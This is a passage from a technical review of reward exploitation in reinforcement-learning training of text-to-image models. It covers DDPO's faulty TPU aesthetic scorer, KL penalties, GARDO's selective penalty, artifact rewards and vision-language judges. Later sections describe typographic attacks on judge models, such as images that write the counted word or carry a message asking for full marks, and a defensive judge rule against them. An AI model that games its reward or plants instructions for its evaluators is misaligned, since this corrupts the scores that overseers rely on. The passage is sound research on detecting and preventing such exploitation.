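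Both explanations could be true, but the drift is a form of exploitation only if cartoons are easier for LLaVA to describe. In that case, part of the rise in the score came from pictures that were no more faithful to the prompt. If the drift came only from the training data, it is a side effect of real success. Scoring cartoons and photographs of the same scenes with LLaVA would help to separate the two explanations, but Black and colleagues report no such test.

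### The faulty aesthetic scorer

The first version of the paper, from May 2023, instead showed stylized line drawings of animals for the aesthetic task. On 12 July 2023, a user of the code, seashell123 (2023), reported in *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* that Black's PyTorch version of DDPO produced no line drawings and that its reward started at about 5.5, higher than the 5.1 at which the paper's curve ended.

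Black replied that he had noticed the same problem. He had run the PyTorch scorer and the original scorer, written with the JAX library, on the same images and got completely different scores. He traced the difference to the CLIP embedding that the aesthetic predictor takes as input. For one test image, identical down to the pixel, the two embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.8, while identical embeddings have a similarity of 1.

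The JAX scorer agreed with PyTorch when Black ran it on an ordinary processor or a graphics card, so the software library was not the cause. The original experiments had run on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. By default, TPUs multiply numbers in a format called bfloat16, even when the program supplies more precise ones. This format keeps 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in the usual 32-bit format, so rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. These small errors can build up over the many layers of a network.

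Black then tried both scorers on images from the LAION dataset. The TPU version gave similar scores to the ugliest meme and the most beautiful painting. In his answer to seashell123, he called the paper's aesthetic results "totally wrong", though he found the line drawings more eye-catching than the correct results. The diagnosis is incomplete because training with Black's PyTorch imitation of the low-precision arithmetic did not bring back the line drawings, even though its scores came close to those from the TPUs. He attributed this to small remaining differences.

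The fault went unnoticed because training showed the usual signs of success. The reward rose, DDPO beat RWR, and the pictures changed in a consistent and attractive way. A rising reward shows that the training algorithm works, but it would rise just as well with a meaningless score. Attractive pictures are also weak evidence, since Stable Diffusion can draw in many pleasing styles and a faulty score may happen to favour one of them. In the turtle example, training found unusual images on which a mostly reliable scorer failed. The TPU scorer, by contrast, failed on ordinary images from the first round, so scoring a few pictures of known quality before training would have revealed the fault.

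A second error, in how the PyTorch version combined gradients from several processors, shows that a rising reward curve doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. In September 2023 Black reported that he had fixed this error and repeated the aesthetic experiment, and that it seemed to perform better.

The paper's account of the scorer changed between versions. In an intermediate version, Black and colleagues replaced the sample pictures but kept the old curves comparing the methods, and added a note that a "subtle bug" had put the scale of the rewards slightly off. This was much milder than Black's own description in the code discussion. Black and colleagues argued that the comparison was still fair because every method had trained on the same reward. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, since methods can be compared on how well they raise any number, but it means that the old curves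 contain no information about aesthetic quality.

The January 2024 version no longer has the note and does not state whether the team repeated the main comparison. At least some of its scores must come from a working scorer, because even the "wolf" score for unchanged Stable Diffusion is well above what the faulty scorer gave after training.

Clark and colleagues had already obtained corrected results from the DDPO team for their own comparison, in which DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Exploitation continued even with the working scorer. Clark and colleagues found that the methods they compared improved the images at first but eventually collapsed into producing very similar high-reward images. They described this as reward hacking and as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. They thought a fast training method can help researchers find these deficiencies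 and build better rewards.

The predictor has nevertheless stayed in use. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, found that LAION had not released a new aesthetic model by January 2026.

### Choosing when to stop

Black and colleagues had no general way to prevent overoptimization, so they went through the checkpoints by hand and took each method's sample images from the last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate. The published images therefore show each method at roughly its best, and anyone who trains on a new reward also has to choose a checkpoint by hand.

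*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, a 2025 paper on a rival method, also takes its DDPO samples from the last checkpoint before significant collapse, but it adds checks that do not depend on visual inspection. With the LAION aesthetic score as the training reward, it measures how well the images match their prompts, how well they score on a separate model of human preference called ImageReward, and how much they differ from one another.

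The 2024 version of *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* includes one test of this type. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, which was built from a large set of human judgements of images and their prompts, and also measured the LAION aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score declined within 25,000 reward queries, half the number used in the runs that compared DDPO with RWR.

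A falling aesthetic score does not prove that the images had become less useful. The aesthetic predictor is only another stand-in for $u$ and does not take the prompt as input, and a picture with the right number of wolves could look less artistic than one with three. But this test has an advantage over all the other cases because it includes a second score that training does not try to raise, which can reveal a problem while the main reward is still rising.

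The same experiment compared DDPO with DPOK, a policy gradient method that Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed independently at about the same time. DPOK also trains on ImageReward, but with a penalty for moving away from the original model. DDPO, without the penalty, scored higher than the results Fan and colleagues had published. The two teams' experiments may have differed in other ways, and training can exploit the reward, so the higher score does not show that the penalty was unnecessary.

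In the May 2023 version, Black and colleagues made overoptimization one of the questions their experiments were meant to answer. By January 2024 they had moved the noise and turtle examples to an appendix. In the discussion they write that they "chose not to study" the problem, and they call it an important area for future work. The paper therefore has pictures of the exploitation but no measurements of how often it happened or how early in training it began.

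## Attempts to prevent reward exploitation, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Black and colleagues knew of no general-purpose method for preventing overoptimization and chose their checkpoints by hand. Since then, researchers have mostly tried either to limit how far training moves the model or to build rewards that are harder to exploit.

Meanwhile, Hugging Face added DDPO to TRL, its library for training models by reinforcement learning, and robotics researchers applied the same idea to robot control in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO, 2024). In DPPO, a diffusion model generates a short sequence of robot movements instead of an image. The robot carries out the sequence, and the next round of denoising starts from its new situation, so the full denoising process that DDPO trains is only one step of a longer decision process. In image generation, the idea of treating denoising as a series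 of decisions has lasted better than the original algorithm. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five different rewards, and DDPO failed on two of them.

### A penalty for leaving the original model

KL regularization is a penalty on how far the trained model's output distribution moves from the original model's. Fan and colleagues made it part of DPOK because a model trained on reward alone may overfit to the reward and lose some of its original skill. Ideally, the penalty would compare the two models' finished images. But that requires the probability of a finished image, which has no usable formula, so they proved an upper bound and penalized that instead:

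$$\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0 \mid c)\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model. Each term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same variance, so it is simply $\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the mean of one number in the image by 0.01 costs 0.005. Moving it by 0.1 costs 0.5, a hundred times as much. DPOK maximizes the reward minus this sum:

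$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c) - \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the sum covers the whole chain, the model also pays for reaching the same pictures through different half-finished images. DPOK's gradient leaves out one term to save computation. That term would account for the way changes at early steps alter the noisy images that later steps receive.

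Fan and colleagues also derived penalties for reward-weighted training of the kind Lee and colleagues had used. One amounts to adding a constant to every reward. Two images with rewards of 1 and 3 normally get weights in the ratio 1:3. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the ratio to 11:13, so training gives the original model's images almost equal weight and stays close to that model's output. Fan and colleagues report that such penalties can reduce over-saturated colours, a common fault of reward-weighted training.

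A short calculation shows when a KL penalty can stop exploitation. If the penalty applies to finished images, the best possible model is the original one reweighted exponentially by reward, as in RWR. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write this as a ratio for any two images $x^1$ and $x^2$:

$$\frac{p^*(x^1)}{p^*(x^2)} = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x^1)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x^1) - r(x^2)}{\lambda}\right)$$

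Let $x^1$ be a picture of eight turtles with "six" written above them and $x^2$ a picture of six turtles, and suppose the lettering earns 0.1 more reward. If the original model drew both equally often, then with $\lambda = 0.04$ the trained model draws the lettered picture about 12 times as often as the correct one. A stronger penalty reduces this factor, but no penalty makes the correct picture more likely than the lettered one. If the original model drew the lettered picture 1,000 times less often, the trained model draws about one for every 80 correct pictures under the same penalty. The penalty therefore works best against exploits that the original model almost never produced, but it equally suppresses rare successes, such as a dolphin on a bicycle.

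### Does the penalty only slow training down?

In 2022 experiments with language models, Gao and colleagues had already found that a KL penalty raised the training reward at a given distance from the original model but did not measurably improve the "gold" reward. The penalty's effect on the gold reward resembled early stopping, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. If the result holds more generally, choosing the right checkpoint can give the same benefit without a penalty.

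Developers still used KL penalties. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, generates a group of images for each prompt and compares each image's reward with the group's average. It also includes a KL penalty to guard against reward hacking.

Liang and colleagues agree with Gao and colleagues. They found that the penalty slows the growth of the reward, but that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach comparable rewards. With GenEval as the reward, the images typically had missing or simplified backgrounds, and with models of human preference they settled into recurring styles and colours. Liang and colleagues compared the runs by eye, and the paper's main text gives no numbers for the comparison.

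He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps, with and without a penalty, and also measured HPSv3, a model of human preference that was not used in training. Without a penalty, GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.94 while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.91. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, HPSv3 rose to 10.17, but GenEval reached only 0.81. The run without a penalty must also have passed through 0.81, and its images may have been just as good at that point, so stopping it early might have worked as well as the penalty.

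In another experiment, He and colleagues found that the penalty limited how much the model improved. They trained the model to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. The trained model succeeded 9% of the time with the penalty at $\lambda = 0.04$ and 28% of the time without it.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

He and colleagues concluded that most images do not need the penalty. Their method, GARDO, looks for images whose training reward is out of line with the opinion of other reward models. For each image $x$, it calculates

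$$U(x) = w(r(x)) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w(\hat r_k(x))$$

where $w$ is the share of the other images in the batch that $x$ beats on a given score, and the $\hat r_k$ are $K$ auxiliary reward models. He and colleagues used two, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary scores. Then $U$ is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and the image is suspicious. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest values, about 10% of them.

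GARDO also updates the reference model against which it measures drift. When the trained model has drifted past a set limit, or after a set number of steps, GARDO replaces the reference with a copy of the current model. This keeps the penalty from growing until it outweighs the reward. It also removes any fixed limit on total drift, so protection against exploitation depends mainly on choosing the right images to penalize.

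GARDO also multiplies each above-average image's normalized reward by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, to keep the model from drawing the same picture repeatedly. It no longer divides rewards by their standard deviation, because the division can magnify tiny and often meaningless differences, as it may have done with DDPO's turtle lettering.

The GenEval runs allow a comparison at nearly equal reward. None of the trained models in this table divided by the standard deviation:

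| Training | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on all images, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term, $\lambda = 0.04$ | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO, $\lambda = 0.04$ | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With the selective penalty alone, the model scores 8.61 on HPSv3, compared with 6.91 for the model without a penalty, although both have nearly the same training reward. Early stopping can't explain this difference. The result is better evidence for regularization than any comparison at equal numbers of steps, but it supports a selective penalty, not the uniform one that Liang and colleagues criticized. GARDO also did better at drawing ten objects, scoring 38%.

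GARDO did not fully prevent exploitation. When He and colleagues trained for accurate lettering, GARDO's accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, but its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51, below the original model's 9.70. GARDO also detects only disagreement between the training reward and the auxiliary models. If they all overrate the same faulty image, $U$ stays low and the image is not penalized.

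### Faults that rewards have in common

Training on several rewards at once has a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues added HPS, a human-preference score, to GenEval and got richer scenes that still contained the requested objects. This delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but with long enough training the model could still come to rely mainly on shortcuts. Liang and colleagues therefore still recommend early stopping.

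Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for faults that different rewards share. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image one discrete token at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence, unlike the diffusion models that DDPO trains. Training details may therefore differ, but diffusion researchers use many of the same reward functions.

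Hong and colleagues trained the model for about 3,000 steps with each of four reward configurations: HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. They tracked these scores and several others, including the aesthetic predictor and DeQA, a measure of image quality.

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
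|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Correct composition, match with the prompt | Vivid, over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear drop reported | Still over-saturated and unrealistic |

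The HPS run broke down soon after step 1,200. Three other measures, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The images are better evidence of reward hacking than the falling scores. Hong and colleagues found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and merged subjects, such as a human body with a bear's head, under all four configurations.

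To test whether the rewards gave lower scores to images with such artifacts, they collected 202 pairs of images with the same prompt, one clean and one with visible artifacts, as labelled by human judgement. A reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give about 50%. The aesthetic predictor, which DDPO had trained on, reached 42% and scored the faulty image higher in 118 pairs. HPS reached 53% and ImageReward 68%. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs, with 143 and 149 ties. These results also matter for GARDO, because its auxiliary models are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

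Hong and colleagues then built a reward for this particular fault. ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of the answer "no":

$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues used an automatic procedure and about 200 labelled images to rewrite the question, without retraining the model. In each round, the procedure collected images that the model had misjudged, proposed new wordings and kept the best ones. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward reached 80% on the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues do not state that they kept these pairs separate from the images used to tune the question, so the figure may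 be too high.

They tested the effect on training with WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores the images. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, which they attribute to less exaggerated colour. Adding ArtifactReward to each of the other configurations also raised realism. However, training on HPS alone had already raised the realism score from the untrained model's 0.36 to 0.45. The results for the larger version of Janus-Pro fit their account better, since HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66.

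Training did not use GPT-4o, which makes these gains more credible than a rise in ArtifactReward itself. But ArtifactReward scores also come from a model, and longer training may produce images that it wrongly rates as clean.

### Vision-language models as judges

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, do without the written description that DDPO's alignment reward had needed from LLaVA. They show the image to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, together with a request to describe it, and calculate how probable the original prompt would be as the answer:

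$$R(x, c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, x, q)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $c_i$ is the prompt's $i$-th token and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is the average of their logarithms, about −0.65. If a better picture raises the probability of "six" to 0.8, the reward rises to about −0.16. Small improvements therefore raise the reward, even when they would not change a written description of the picture.

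This sensitivity mattered. When Liu and colleagues asked the same vision-language model to score each image, it often gave every image for a prompt the same score, and the trained generator did slightly worse than the original. After training with PromptEcho, the image generator Z-Image followed the prompt better in 61.5% of comparisons and worse in 34.7%, and its GenEval counting score rose from 0.75 to 0.85.

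Liu and colleagues did not test resistance to exploitation. They evaluated the results with judges other than the training reward, so the gains in prompt following are unlikely to have come only from errors in Qwen's judgement. But in the pairwise comparison, they instructed the judge, a Gemini model, to ignore aesthetics, artistic quality and realism, so that comparison could not have revealed the kind of artifacts that Hong and colleagues found. The formula does not rule out a typographic attack either, because writing the word "six" in the picture might also make "six" a more probable answer.

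Tencent's WeChat Vision team addressed unwanted writing directly in *WeLM-Image*, published in November 2026. Before training, the team labels each prompt according to whether text may reasonably appear in the picture. The reward function penalizes any visible text if the label rules text out, and only misspelled or malformed text if the label allows it. A prompt for six turtles on a beach would presumably be labeled as ruling text out, so lettering like "sixx ttutttas" would lower the reward. A correctly spelled caption could still avoid a penalty if the label allowed text.

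Three other rewards cover prompt alignment, aesthetics and natural appearance. For alignment, a program splits the prompt into separate requirements before any image is generated, and the judge must cite visible evidence for its decision on each one. The aesthetic reward includes a detector for deformed objects and bodies, the same fault that ArtifactReward targets. In describing these rewards, the team does not report any measurement of how much exploitation they prevent.

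NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (November 2026) takes a different precaution by instructing its judge, a vision-language model, to treat text in prompts and images "as content, never as instructions". The judge scores each image for technical quality and up to six aspects of prompt alignment. The generator builds images from tokens, like Janus-Pro, and NVIDIA trained it without an explicit KL penalty.

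This should help against a picture that contains a message to the judge, such as a request for full marks. The turtle lettering contained no such message, so the separate score for subjects and their number is probably more useful against it. Suppose an image gets 0.2 for subjects and number, 1.0 for attributes and 1.0 for scene and style, and the other aspects do not apply. With NVIDIA's weights the average would be 0.6, but a score of 0.3 or less for subjects and number caps the alignment total at 0.35, so an attractive scene cannot make up for a wrong count.

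The limit works only if the judge counts correctly, and NVIDIA's description of the training does not include a test with misleading text in the image.
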